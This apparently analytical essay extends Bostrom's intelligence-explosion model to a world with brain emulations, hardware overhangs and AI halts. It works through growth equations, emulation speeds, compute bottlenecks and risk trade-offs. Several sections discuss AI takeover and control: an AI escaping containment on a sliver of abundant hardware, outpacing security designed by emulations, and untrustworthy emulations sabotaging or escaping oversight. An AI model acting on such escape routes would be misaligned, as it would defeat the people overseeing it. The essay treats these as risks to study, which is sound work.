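Let *I* be the AI's intelligence, which also measures the effort it can put into improving itself, and let *c* be the effort everyone else puts in. At first the AI contributes almost nothing. Bostrom supposes that a constant outside effort doubles its intelligence every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of better hardware and software combined. Steady doubling from constant effort means that a gain of a given size gets easier as the AI gets smarter, so recalcitrance falls as 1/*I* and

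dI/dt = c · I

Eventually *I* reaches *c*, and the AI contributes as much as everybody else. Bostrom calls this the crossover. From then on its own effort has to be counted too:

dI/dt = (c + I) · I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months and the one after that less than five. In the model, *I* becomes infinite exactly 18 months after the crossover. Bostrom expects physical limits to stop the growth first, but before they did, the AI would become more than a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the crossover.

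### Adding emulations and an overhang

Bostrom doesn't apply this example to a second transition. The extension that follows is not his, and it changes two things. Emulated researchers could supply more outside effort, which becomes *C* instead of *c*. A compute overhang could let the AI start with more capability, *I*₀, because its owners could run more copies straight away. The time to the explosion is then

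t = ∫ dI / [I(C + I)] = (1/C) · ln(1 + C/I₀)

where the integral runs from *I*₀ to infinity. Setting *C* and *I*₀ both equal to *c* gives back Bostrom's 18 months. In the table, *c* keeps its original value as the unit, and all the extra outside effort comes from emulations that think ten times faster than humans.

| Outside effort | AI's starting capability | Calendar months | Subjective months for those outside |
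|---|---|---|---|
| c | c | 18 | 18 |
| 10c | c | 6.2 | 62 |
| c | 10c | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10c | 10c | 1.8 | 18 |

With both changes, the takeoff is ten times faster for biological humans than in Bostrom's example, but the emulations have the same amount of time to think as humans would have had without emulations.

That result depends on where the extra effort comes from. Ten times as many emulations running at human speed would also supply 10*c*, and the explosion would still come after 1.8 months. But those emulations would also experience 1.8 months, so the extra copies would speed up the AI without giving anyone more time to think.

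If emulated researchers are as numerous as human ones would have been, but think *k* times faster, and the AI starts with *m* times its original capability, their subjective time is

18 · log₂(1 + k/m) months

Only the ratio of *k* to *m* matters. Emulations are better off than humans are in the original example if their speed exceeds the AI's head start, and worse off otherwise. Suppose AI gets 1% of the hardware and puts the same share of its workforce into AI research as the emulations do. If the efficiency ratio is 10, the AI starts with a tenth of the emulations' research effort, and the emulations have 62 subjective months. If the ratio is 1,250, the AI starts with 12.5 times their effort, and they have two subjective months.

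All these figures depend on recalcitrance continuing to fall. If it stayed at its crossover value, intelligence would grow exponentially and never explode. A thousandfold gain would then take about 13 years in Bostrom's original case. With ten times the outside effort and ten times the starting capability, the AI would reach the same level in 8.5 years, about a third sooner instead of ten times sooner. The model also treats a thousand dim researchers as equivalent to one very bright one, and it leaves out experiments, factories and rival projects.

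### How fast could emulations run?

Bostrom's account is reassuring largely because emulations would run so fast. In his example of a careful frontrunner, they run at 100,000 times human speed, so a six-month lead gives them fifty thousand subjective years to work on the control problem. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a comment in which Shulman imagines emulated workers with "a thousandfold or millionfold speedup".

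Such numbers come from comparing brains with electronics. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres per second, and light travels 2.5 million times faster. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor can complete two billion steps each second. If engineers could fit an emulation's hardware into a space about the size of a brain, running it at 100,000 times human speed would seem to be well within physical limits.

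Present chips allow far less. The detailed brain model updates 10,000 times per simulated second, so each update can take 100 microseconds at human speed and 20 at five times human speed. If 20,000 H100s share the work, each one handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, that leaves about nine microseconds for synapses and for signals between chips. At ten times human speed, each update can take only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neuron updates alone.

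Adding chips would reduce the arithmetic each one has to do, but signals would still have to travel between them. At 100 times human speed, each update has to finish in one microsecond, which is about as long as a message takes to make a round trip across a computer network. At 1,000 times, light covers only 30 metres per update, and the millions of H100s needed for the arithmetic would fill many buildings. Programmers could ease this constraint somewhat, because signals between distant brain regions take a millisecond or more and needn't arrive within one update. Still, a limit of about five times human speed is reasonable for emulations on today's hardware. The researchers running at 1,000 times human speed in earlier examples would need a different kind of computer as well as a bigger one.

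The next table uses the same model to show how much this matters. In every case, the AI starts with ten times its original capability. In the last column, the emulations do nothing to improve the AI, so dI/dt = *I*² and the explosion comes after 2.6 calendar months, however fast the emulations run.

| Emulation speed | Calendar time | Subjective time | Subjective time if they don't help the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
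| 1 | 2.5 months | 2.5 months | 2.6 months |
| 5 | 2.1 months | 10.5 months | 13 months |
| 1,000 | 3.6 days | 10 years | 220 years |
| 100,000 | 1.7 hours | 20 years | 22,000 years |

Fast emulations who work on the AI lose most of the extra subjective time their speed would give them, because their work makes the AI improve much sooner. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 times human speed only doubles their subjective time. If they don't work on the AI, their subjective time grows in proportion to their speed. At five times human speed, the difference is small whether or not they work on the AI, and no one gets close to Bostrom's fifty millennia.

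An AI's own speed also matters. Even at five times human speed, an emulation would write far more slowly than current language models. Hardware that let emulations run faster, such as chips with quicker links between them, would probably speed up many AI systems too.

### Would research keep getting easier?

Bostrom's example is very generous about research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation:

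dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing to reach a given level of ability. *L* is the amount of research labour. A value of λ below 1 means doubling the researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate work or get in each other's way. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Now suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of *N* chips, and that the number of AIs those chips can run rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *L* = *NA* gives a growth rate of

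(dA/dt) / A = N^λ · A^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Bostrom's example corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, so past discoveries don't make new ones harder to find.

In this model, ten times the hardware makes the same progress happen ten times faster, but it doesn't change whether progress accelerates or gradually slows. So if Shulman's equation for emulated researchers follows a simple power law, it doesn't support his claim that a large enough increase in hardware could turn steady progress into an explosion.

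For present AI, the evidence on returns leans towards acceleration. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of a quantity *r* for three subfields of AI research. This *r* corresponds to λ/β here, so progress accelerates if it is above 1, and the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty large.

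An overhang would shorten that year and a half. If λ were ½, 100 times as much hardware would make progress ten times faster and bring the tenfold acceleration in under two months. Emulations would need to think ten times faster than humans to experience that period as a year and a half. An AI project could also avoid some of the loss from crowding by running its researchers faster instead of running more of them, as far as its chips allowed.

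Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI already contributes enough to its own improvement to keep progress accelerating without growth in staff or computing. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and find that, for this to happen, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents came into use, though it is rising. So the feedback loop in Bostrom's equation exists, but in September 2026 it was probably still too weak to sustain itself.

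These estimates come from companies that employ human researchers. In an emulation economy, people would already have found many of the easy ideas, perhaps including some that made emulations cheaper and also apply to AI. That would raise recalcitrance at the start of the takeoff, though de novo AI might open up a new set of easy ideas.

### Computers for experiments

AI research requires both minds to come up with ideas and computers to test them. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which Cunningham and colleagues regard as an early formal treatment of takeoff, gave computing a central role. Researchers have since examined whether a shortage of computing power could stop an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

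In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu try to measure how easily thinking can replace computing in AI research. In their baseline model the two are good substitutes, so a lab with more researchers can get by with fewer experiments. In another version, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, the two are almost perfect complements, and a million extra researchers achieve little without more chips. The available data don't show which version is right. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed, because developers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments and might learn to do it better.

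This bottleneck would be less severe in an emulation economy, for a reason none of these papers considers. Suppose a lab employs 1,000 emulated researchers, each of whom needs 20,000 H100-equivalents, for a total of 20 million. If the lab replaces them with 1,000 equally able AIs that need 16 chips each, it needs only 16,000 and has more than 19.9 million left for experiments. This largely removes the shortage of computers without changing the number of researchers. If minds and computers are complements, this may be the most important way an overhang speeds up the takeoff. The effect would be much smaller if emulations had become so efficient that replacing each one freed only a few chips.

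People can also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, some of which only humans can do. Better technology gets more AI research out of each unit of computing and shrinks the share of tasks that still need a human. The paper leaves out computing for training and experiments, so it covers only the replacement of human researchers by AI.

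In an emulation economy, emulations could do the "human-only" tasks that a new AI was still bad at, and employers could copy the ones who did them best. An AI with large gaps in its abilities could therefore contribute to an intelligence explosion earlier than it could in our world, where it would have to wait for a small number of people who need sleep. Emulations working as the AI's research assistants would make the transition more explosive, at least in calendar time, whereas Bostrom presents fast and numerous emulations as a reason for it to be less explosive.

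### Training runs and factories

Some delays don't depend on how fast anyone thinks. Chan and colleagues say the most important of these is probably the training run, which can take three months or more. If each new generation of AI needed a three-month run, ten generations would take two and a half years, and an explosion after 1.8 months would be impossible. Developers might shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training, but nobody knows how much time this would save.

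Such delays help fast emulations more than any other factor in this section, because they hold the AI back in calendar time while the emulations keep thinking. Two and a half years of training runs is more than twelve subjective years for emulations running at five times human speed, and 2,500 for those running at 1,000 times.

Factories are slower still, so Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, which can be used for research almost immediately. An emulation economy would build faster than ours, but only modestly faster under Hanson's slower growth model. In two and a half months, the stock of hardware would grow by only about a fifth if it doubled every ten months, but almost sixfold if it doubled every month.

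In the slower economy, the hardware already in place would largely determine the speed of the takeoff in its first few months, and new chips would matter later. Bostrom suggests that customising chips for a particular mind could give a one-off gain of ten to a hundred times. If the economy's chips suited emulations, AI might get that gain only after factories had switched to making chips for AI, which would bring a second burst of progress.

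These delays also weaken one objection to a fast takeoff, which is that research projects have never gone from plainly inferior to plainly superhuman results in days because scientists have to design, test and debug at a human pace. That is a reasonable inference from the record, but researchers in an emulation economy might not work at a human pace. The objection is stronger for physical experiments, construction and permits, which fast thinking speeds up much less.

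Another objection is that there would be little overhang, because nobody with a promising AI would develop it for years on a small computer while much larger ones were available. By the time the AI worked, it would already be using about as much hardware as its makers could get. This is probably right about idle hardware, but the objection is weaker in an emulation economy, where the project might have spent all it could afford and still be using a tiny fraction of the world's computers. Once its AI worked, the project could afford many more.

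### Hanson and Yudkowsky on runaway improvement

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2008 debate on whether a self-improving AI could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson compared such an AI to an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and used its own inventions to develop more. Engelbart saw what computers could do long before most people, yet his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community and leak from one group to another.

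Hanson counted three sudden accelerations in history, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He therefore expected further jumps in the whole world's growth rate, but he did not expect one small team to outpace the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak, because better computers made the team only slightly more productive and didn't redesign the engineers' brains. He compared such loops to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others, and if the average number of further splits is below one, the reaction dies out. Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a control rod until the average was 1.0006, and the reaction began to double every two minutes. A small change in a loop's strength can determine whether a process dies out or runs away, as the comparison of λ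 with β also implies.

One of Yudkowsky's posts, "Sustained Strong Recursion", applies this to emulations. Suppose chip engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then become emulations running on their own chips. The next doubling still takes 18 months of their time, but only nine by the calendar once they are running twice as fast. In symbols, if *y* is the subjective time that has passed, in suitable units, then

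dy/dt = e^y

and *y* becomes infinite at a finite date. This is the same mathematics as Bostrom's example with no outside help, and with continuous improvement the explosion comes after 26 months in both. Someone living inside this economy would notice nothing odd about its progress. If the engineers suddenly received chips 64 times faster, progress would run 64 times faster by the calendar, while to them the planets would simply seem to slow down.

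Yudkowsky didn't offer this model as a forecast. He thought it missed the most interesting part because its emulations get faster but no smarter, and he expected better-designed minds to achieve things that faster or more numerous ones couldn't. Hanson objected that the model was "extremely stark" and left out what even the simplest standard growth models include. He also repeated that people make the easiest gains first, and that a model in which something explodes is no evidence that it will.

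The later estimates of returns support Yudkowsky's claim that a runaway feedback loop is possible in AI research, but they also all show diminishing returns, as Hanson insisted. They provide little evidence about whether one project would get far ahead. Hanson asked why innovations found by one AI wouldn't soon spread to others, and such innovations might spread very quickly in an emulation economy full of fast, observant competitors.

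AI innovations wouldn't spread to emulations as easily as they would between AI projects. Hanson attributed humans' huge lead over chimpanzees to the difficulty of passing useful innovations between species. Yudkowsky pointed out that people couldn't install an AI's improved cortical algorithm in their own heads, and an emulation could do so only by giving up some of the brain structure that made it an emulation. By Hanson's own reasoning, AI projects might stay fairly close to one another while AI as a whole left emulations far behind.

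### Who would stand aside?

Even a project with a very strong feedback loop would need hardware quickly. Shulman's essays in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection suggest how an emulation project could get it, and a later AI project could use the same methods. A government could give the project a large part of the country's server farms. A private firm could sell music, games and books online without revealing who had made them, or secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and executives and promise them a share of the results.

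In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman imagines a server farm with millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all expert in one programming language. When a new language becomes popular, copies of Bob, a programmer who knows it, can pay more for the hardware, and the Alices learn that their landlord is about to switch them off. Shulman doubts that they would accept this without resisting, and expects other emulations who feared the same fate to join them.

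Shulman was arguing against Hanson's view that biological humans could keep their wealth as owners of capital in such an economy. But his argument also bears on how quickly AI could take over the hardware. If owners could reliably make whole families of copies accept eviction, they would already be used to replacing millions of minds at short notice, and AI could be running on the hardware within days. If they couldn't, the emulations might have won secure rights to their machines long before AI arrived. The takeoff would then have to begin either on whatever hardware the AI's owners could get without evicting anyone, or with a fight over the rest.

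## Would a more abrupt takeoff change Bostrom's verdict?

A faster takeoff isn't necessarily more dangerous. On pages 240 and 241, Bostrom lists several ways a hardware overhang could affect the danger. Most are bad, but he thinks one is partly good. He is writing about the arrival of AI in general, and a world full of emulations would change how each of these effects works.

### Less time to respond

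A faster takeoff gives people less chance to notice and correct problems before it is over. In an emulation economy, this would hurt biological humans most. If the takeoff lasted four weeks, their governments would barely have time to meet, while emulations running at five times human speed would experience the same period as almost five months. Biological humans would therefore depend on the emulations to react well.

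In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, Hanson sees an advantage in having emulations in charge of the response. If nobody can prove beforehand that an AI is safe, people will have to control it as they go along, which should work better when the controllers are many and fast compared with the AI. An overhang weakens this argument because, with an efficiency ratio of 1,250, AIs on 1% of the hardware would outnumber the emulations by more than twelve to one. Hanson gives the argument little weight anyway, because he doubts that a single machine would suddenly take over the world.

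### Containing an AI

One way to contain a dangerous AI is to keep it from getting more hardware. Bostrom points out that this is harder when processors are fast, since the AI needs fewer of them to improve itself.

The total amount of hardware matters, although it doesn't affect the number of AIs per emulation. Suppose an AI would be beyond anyone's control once it had a million copies of itself, each running on 16 H100-equivalents. In a world with 40 million H100-equivalents, it would need 40% of them, and people would notice. In an economy with enough hardware for a billion emulations, it would need less than a millionth of the total. Even if security protected 99.999% of that hardware, the rest would be more than ten times what the AI needed.

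Emulations could also guard computers more closely than biological humans can. Bostrom quotes Shulman's suggestion that a state could test one loyal emulation very carefully and then copy it billions of times to staff its police and civil service. A fresh copy would replace each old one after a short period of work, to keep their loyalties from drifting. There could be "one such copy for every other resident". Shulman says they could police weapons of mass destruction and experiments on emulations, and they could presumably look for unauthorised AI too. But Shulman also warns that a government could use them to create a permanent totalitarian state, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

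### Small projects and close races

Large projects can usually afford better computers than small ones. An overhang makes this advantage less important, and Bostrom thinks that could add to the risk if large projects are more likely to solve the control problem and to have acceptable goals.

How far this applies to an emulation economy depends on how people develop AI there. If they only need a new idea, a small firm could test it cheaply, because running a few AIs would take less hardware than running one emulated employee. But if they need a training run that occupies 1% of the world's computers for twelve days, small firms could not develop AI.

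Copying could remove another advantage of large projects, their ability to attract the best researchers, though Bostrom doesn't discuss this. Today, those researchers can work in only one place at a time. If they were emulations and would work for anyone who paid, a firm with ten employees could have ten of the best researchers, and so could all its competitors.

Bostrom's model of an AI race suggests that a race among many teams of similar ability would be dangerous (p. 247). Each team's performance is its ability minus whatever it gives up by taking precautions, and the team with the best performance builds the AI. If all the teams are equally able, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so they all end up taking none. The risk falls when differences in ability matter more and rises with the number of teams. An emulation economy could have many teams of nearly equal ability, which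 is close to the worst case.

One reason for hope is that teams in the model take more care when they have a stake in each other's success. Rival teams made up of copies of the same few people might mind losing to each other less.

Bostrom also describes an exception in an endnote. If the control problem is far harder than building AI, and small projects vary more in competence than large ones, a small project might be more likely to have the extraordinary ability needed to solve the control problem. But this helps only if that exceptional project builds AI first.

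### One power in charge

A faster takeoff makes it more likely that one power ends up in control of the world. Bostrom counts this as partly good because that power could prevent wars and arms races. He thinks that benefit might be worth some extra risk during the takeoff.

One power could easily gain a decisive advantage in a second transition. Bostrom imagines two emulation powers only a few days apart (p. 177). If emulations do research thousands or millions of times faster than biological humans, a few days could be enough for the leader to develop AI and gain that advantage, unless spies spread the technology just as quickly. The leader might also be more willing to attack, since the prospect of losing nine tenths of its population would hardly deter it if it could restore them from backups.

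The benefit might be smaller than in a world without emulations, because emulations could already be better than we are at cooperating on a large scale. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. If one such group already governed the world, a fast AI takeoff would bring no further benefit of this kind. If several were competing, the takeoff could settle the contest, but a group would win only if it could control its AI.

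### How much could emulations prepare?

The main consideration on the other side is the work that emulations could do before anyone builds the AI. In Bostrom's example, a six-month lead gives emulations running at 100,000 times human speed fifty thousand years of subjective time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, puts the limit for present chips at five times human speed, which would give them two and a half years.

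Salamon makes the same argument, based on joint work with Shulman, but with a longer lead. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. A four-year lead becomes four thousand years at 1,000 times human speed, and even at five times it becomes twenty years, still enough for a lot of research.

Extra time to think helps with some tasks more than others, however. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* discusses a room from a Japanese cartoon in which a year passes for every day outside. Researchers in this room couldn't order a part they had forgotten, and they could waste the whole year on a mistake that any outsider would have noticed. Emulations would be better off because they could stay in contact with the world, do something else while they waited, and avoid getting old. But they would still have to wait for anything that takes calendar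 time.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows how much this matters. If a share *f* of a job has to go at normal speed and the rest goes *k* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*)

Suppose a tenth of the work on the control problem consists of experiments that nobody can speed up. Emulations running at 100,000 times human speed would then make progress only about ten times faster than humans. A six-month lead would be worth five years of human research, rather than the 50,000 years it would be worth if all the work could be sped up. At five times human speed, the same lead would be worth about 1.8 years. On these assumptions, running the emulations 20,000 times slower would reduce the value of the lead by less than two-thirds.

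The right value for *f* isn't clear. Bostrom thinks the control problem depends heavily on foresight and theoretical insight, which suggests a low value. But if researchers have to train AIs and watch how they behave, *f* could be much more than a tenth.

The emulations would also have to be trustworthy. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, warns that the first useful emulations might be closer to brain-damaged amnesiacs, whom engineers had altered to work better, than to faithful copies of carefully chosen people. A project could lose its lead by waiting for better ones. It could instead use untrustworthy emulations to develop trustworthy ones, but humans would have to check their work to prevent sabotage or escape, which would slow the project. Shulman argues that it could still go much faster than with humans alone.

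*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is more skeptical. Drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably change how people think, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might be effectively drunk or insane. The memo also questions whether even a perfect copy of a good person would stay trustworthy in an emulation's strange circumstances.

Preparing slowly also leaves more time for hardware to accumulate, a drawback that none of these sources mentions. Emulations running at 100,000 times human speed could do twenty years of thinking in less than two hours, during which the world's stock of hardware would hardly change. At five times human speed, the same thinking would take four years. If the stock doubles every ten months, it would grow about 28-fold in that time. The extra hardware would make an AI harder to contain and allow larger training runs. Emulations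 that run only a little faster than humans would therefore have to weigh the benefit of another year of safety research against the risk from the computers built during that year.

### Comparing the two paths

Bostrom gives a formula for the total risk of building emulations first in an endnote on page 301. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the emulation transition ends in an existential catastrophe, and *p*₂ the probability that the AI transition does if humanity survives the first one. The total risk is

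*p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂

If *q* is the risk of building AI first, the emulation path is safer when this total is less than *q*. Rearranging gives a limit on the risk of the second transition, which Bostrom doesn't work out:

*p*₂ < (*q* − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₁)

Nobody knows the real probabilities, so these are invented to show how sensitive the verdict is. Suppose building AI first carries a 30% risk and the emulation transition a 10% risk. The emulation path is then safer only if *p*₂, the risk from the later AI transition, is below about 22%. If careful preparation keeps *p*₂ at 15%, the total risk is 23.5%, and emulations should come first. If an overhang raises *p*₂ to 25%, the total is 32.5%, and AI should come first.

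In that last case, the AI transition is still less dangerous with emulations (25%) than without them (30%). So even if Bostrom is right that emulations would make the AI transition safer, an overhang could still make it a mistake to build them first.

The answer also depends on how dangerous it would be to build AI first. The next table keeps the risk of the emulation transition at 10%. The last column shows how much having emulations must reduce the risk of the AI transition, compared with building AI first, for the emulation path to break even.

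| Risk if AI comes first | Highest acceptable risk in the second transition | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 3% |
| 50% | 44% | 11% |
| 30% | 22% | 26% |
| 15% | 6% | 63% |

This fits Bostrom's view that the emulation path should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humans managing an AI transition. Someone who expects an 80% chance of disaster can accept a large overhang as long as emulations still help a little. Someone who expects a 15% chance has good reason to build AI first even without an overhang. The overhang is most likely to change the minds of people in between, who think emulations would help enough to justify a second dangerous transition, but only barely.

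The formula leaves out dangers unrelated to either transition. Hanson thinks emulations would reduce these dangers, because they would make civilisation richer and could survive biological disasters especially well. But Bostrom notes that superintelligence could remove many other existential risks, so a long wait for AI might be dangerous if those risks are high.

### Starting with fewer computers

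Developing emulations earlier, while computers are still scarce, might lower the danger. Eckersley and Sandberg think this would make the arrival of emulations safer. Hanson thinks the transition would be least disruptive if computing power were the last technology to be ready, and most disruptive if models of brain cells were. He would therefore speed up work on cell models the most, speed up scanning somewhat less, and slightly delay progress in computing.

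Bostrom would rather speed up scanning than cell modeling, because better cell models are more likely to help people build neuromorphic AI. Better scanning would also make it easier to copy many different people, so the first emulations would be less likely to be copies of just a few.

In Sandberg's simulations, neuroscience was the last requirement to be met far more often than scanning was. If that is about right, Hanson's plan would do more to make computing the bottleneck, though it doesn't address Bostrom's worry about neuromorphic AI.

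The main objection to starting earlier is that an emulation economy that starts with few computers can still build an enormous number before AI arrives. Energy shortages might slow this growth. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, the first emulations use much more energy than a human brain, and in some a single emulation uses more than the world's current electricity production. But emulations would have strong reasons to become more efficient, and greater efficiency would ease the shortage.

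Starting earlier also leaves less time to prepare for emulations themselves. Bostrom notes that it changes which arrives first only if AI would otherwise have beaten emulations by a small margin.

### Protecting computers from theft

The worry that Eckersley and Sandberg have about stolen processing time applies to both transitions, so better computer security would help in each.

But security wouldn't stop an AI project from renting computers, and it might not work against an AI that was better at finding weaknesses than the emulations who designed the defences. It could also let owners keep inspectors out of their computers. Bostrom warns that digital minds could work on a new generation of AI without leaving much physical evidence, behind encryption that investigators might not be able to break (p. 181).

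### Limiting how much hardware AI can use

Governments could also limit the share of the world's hardware that any one AI project may use. This would address the overhang directly, but the limit might have to be very low. Suppose they wanted at most one AI for every ten emulations. AI could then use 1% of the hardware if the efficiency ratio were 10, but only 0.008% if it were 1,250. The limit would also have to cover all projects together, since otherwise a company could split its project into smaller ones.

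The biggest difficulty would be catching people who broke the rule. Bostrom suggests that inspectors could use reliable lie detectors and regularly ask important officials whether they knew of any violations. But an official could order a secret project, tell the staff to hide it from everyone including the official, and then have the memory of the order erased. An emulation could erase the memory quite easily by going back to a copy saved the day before.

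Even if inspectors found a violation, somebody would have to stop it. Withdrawing from the agreement would not punish a power whose AI had already given it a decisive advantage. Bostrom considers giving an independent agency enough force to overrule any signatory, but such an agency would in effect rule the world. Rival powers would need to agree on how to build it and find a way to ensure its loyalty before any of them had an AI strong enough to resist it.

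## What if AI already exists and is held back while emulations are built?

In 2014 nobody had human-level AI or working emulations, so Bostrom could reasonably ask which should come first. By late 2026 AI is far ahead. Language models write software and do many other kinds of paid work, while the best attempts to emulate a whole brain are simplified models of very small animals. An emulation economy is still possible, but probably only if people hold AI back while they build emulations.

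### How far emulation has come

The fruit fly is the most advanced case. In September 2026, a team led by the Janelia Research Campus published a wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons.

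The fly's map, like the roundworm's, omits the exact strength of each synapse, signal delays, and the electrical properties of each neuron. Soon after the map came out, people used it to make videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The maker of one demo admitted that the demo had learned a single music track, couldn't play others, and made little use of what the fly saw.

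Eon Systems, a startup, made a stronger claim in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said it had connected a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and the program uses only a few of them. These steer separate walking software, which engineers trained to imitate a fly. Vision has little effect on what the virtual fly does, and learning is largely missing.

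Zanichelli and colleagues say that a brain emulation must at least include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, represent different types of cell, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. Eon's fly meets much of this minimum, but it seems to fall short on cell types because, according to Mineault, the brain model it builds on gives every neuron the same electrical parameters. An emulation could also meet the minimum without being able to learn, which almost any job would require.

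Work on mice is at an earlier stage. The Allen Institute helped simulate a mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A detailed map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain has just over half a billion synapses (Princeton University, 2025), so most of the wiring in the simulation must be estimated.

Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a young zebrafish in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s, and a human by the late 2040s. The human date is optimistic, and Schons says it could be off by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives an estimate of a few decades, but it draws on the same report, so it isn't an independent check. Schons also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains. It therefore couldn't be a copy of a particular lawyer or engineer,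 so Hanson's economy of copied experts would come later still.

### Why emulations would need a halt

AI is already speeding up some of this work. PATHFINDER, a Google program that traces neurons through brain images, reduces human checking by a factor of about 80. Schons doubts AI will speed up the whole process as much, because the process has dozens of steps that depend on one another, many of which involve handling tissue.

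The 2026 LessWrong memo that put the speed limit for emulations at five times human speed also asks how long emulation would take if superhuman AI did the research. Three steps would still take months:

- Working out how neurons change as they learn would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature.
- Scanning and emulating at least one mouse, then checking the result against real behaviour, would take 2 to 4 months.
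- Scanning a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months. Finishing in three months would require roughly 64,000 microscopes of a kind that nobody yet makes in such numbers.

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. According to the memo, the total could be about six months if nearly everything works the first time, but more than a year is more realistic.

The AI would have been available for work the whole time emulations were being built. The first emulations would cost tens to hundreds of times as much per hour as a skilled human, and the AI would cost far less than either. Employers would therefore have no reason to hire emulations, and AI developers would have no reason to wait for them. The memo concludes that emulations could affect the AI transition only under a global moratorium. It puts the chance of this at about 1%, by multiplying a 10% chance that emulations would offer a safety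 benefit nobody could get more cheaply by a 10% chance that world politics would then allow a moratorium. Both 10% figures are guesses, but the economic argument doesn't depend on them.

Another difficulty, which the memo doesn't discuss, is that stopping AI from improving wouldn't remove the AI people already use. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause AI development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. AI that good could probably help people build emulations within those five years, but it would also leave the emulations very little paid work.

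If governments instead stopped AI at about its present level, emulations would have more jobs to fill, but they might take decades to build, and the halt would have to last that long. A halt with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years.

Governments could try to avoid this dilemma by allowing strong AI in brain research and banning it from most other work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes something similar, with people still able to use narrow AI systems for problems in biology and medicine during a long moratorium. Nobody knows whether narrow systems would be enough to develop emulation quickly. But some arrangement like this seems necessary for an emulation economy to develop in a world that already has capable AI.

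### What a halt does to the overhang

In the scenarios considered so far, the hardware stock grows until somebody in the emulation economy discovers how to build AI. If AI already existed and governments had halted its use, the trained models would be stored as files, and their owners could start running them the day the halt ended. The size of the overhang would then depend on how long governments kept the halt in place, and emulations could not shorten that time by thinking faster.

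Developers could also train better models straight away. Gan uses a simple equation for this:

rate of progress = φ(*F*) · (*xK*)^½

Here *F* is the ability of the best AI, and φ(*F*) is how much that AI speeds up research. *K* is the stock of computing, and *x* is the share of it that goes to AI research. Gan assumes an exponent that makes four times as much computing double the rate of progress. In Gan's example, computing doubles every six months, and AI takes 18 months to get from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The 18 months is the AI Futures Project's judgement.

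Suppose a halt begins at the start of those 18 months and lasts *d* months, while the stock of chips keeps growing. Gan's equations imply that after the halt, the same progress takes

12 · log₂(1 + 1.83 / 2^(*d*/12)) months

This gives 18 months with no halt and 11 months after a one-year halt. The next table applies the same method to slower hardware growth. In the top row, the hardware stock stays constant during the halt and then doubles every six months. The middle row uses the ten-month doubling time from Hanson's slower growth model.

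| Hardware during the halt | Takeoff after a two-year halt | Takeoff after a five-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 18 months | 18 months |
| Doubles every ten months | 11 months | 3.7 months |
| Doubles every six months | 6.5 months | 1 month |

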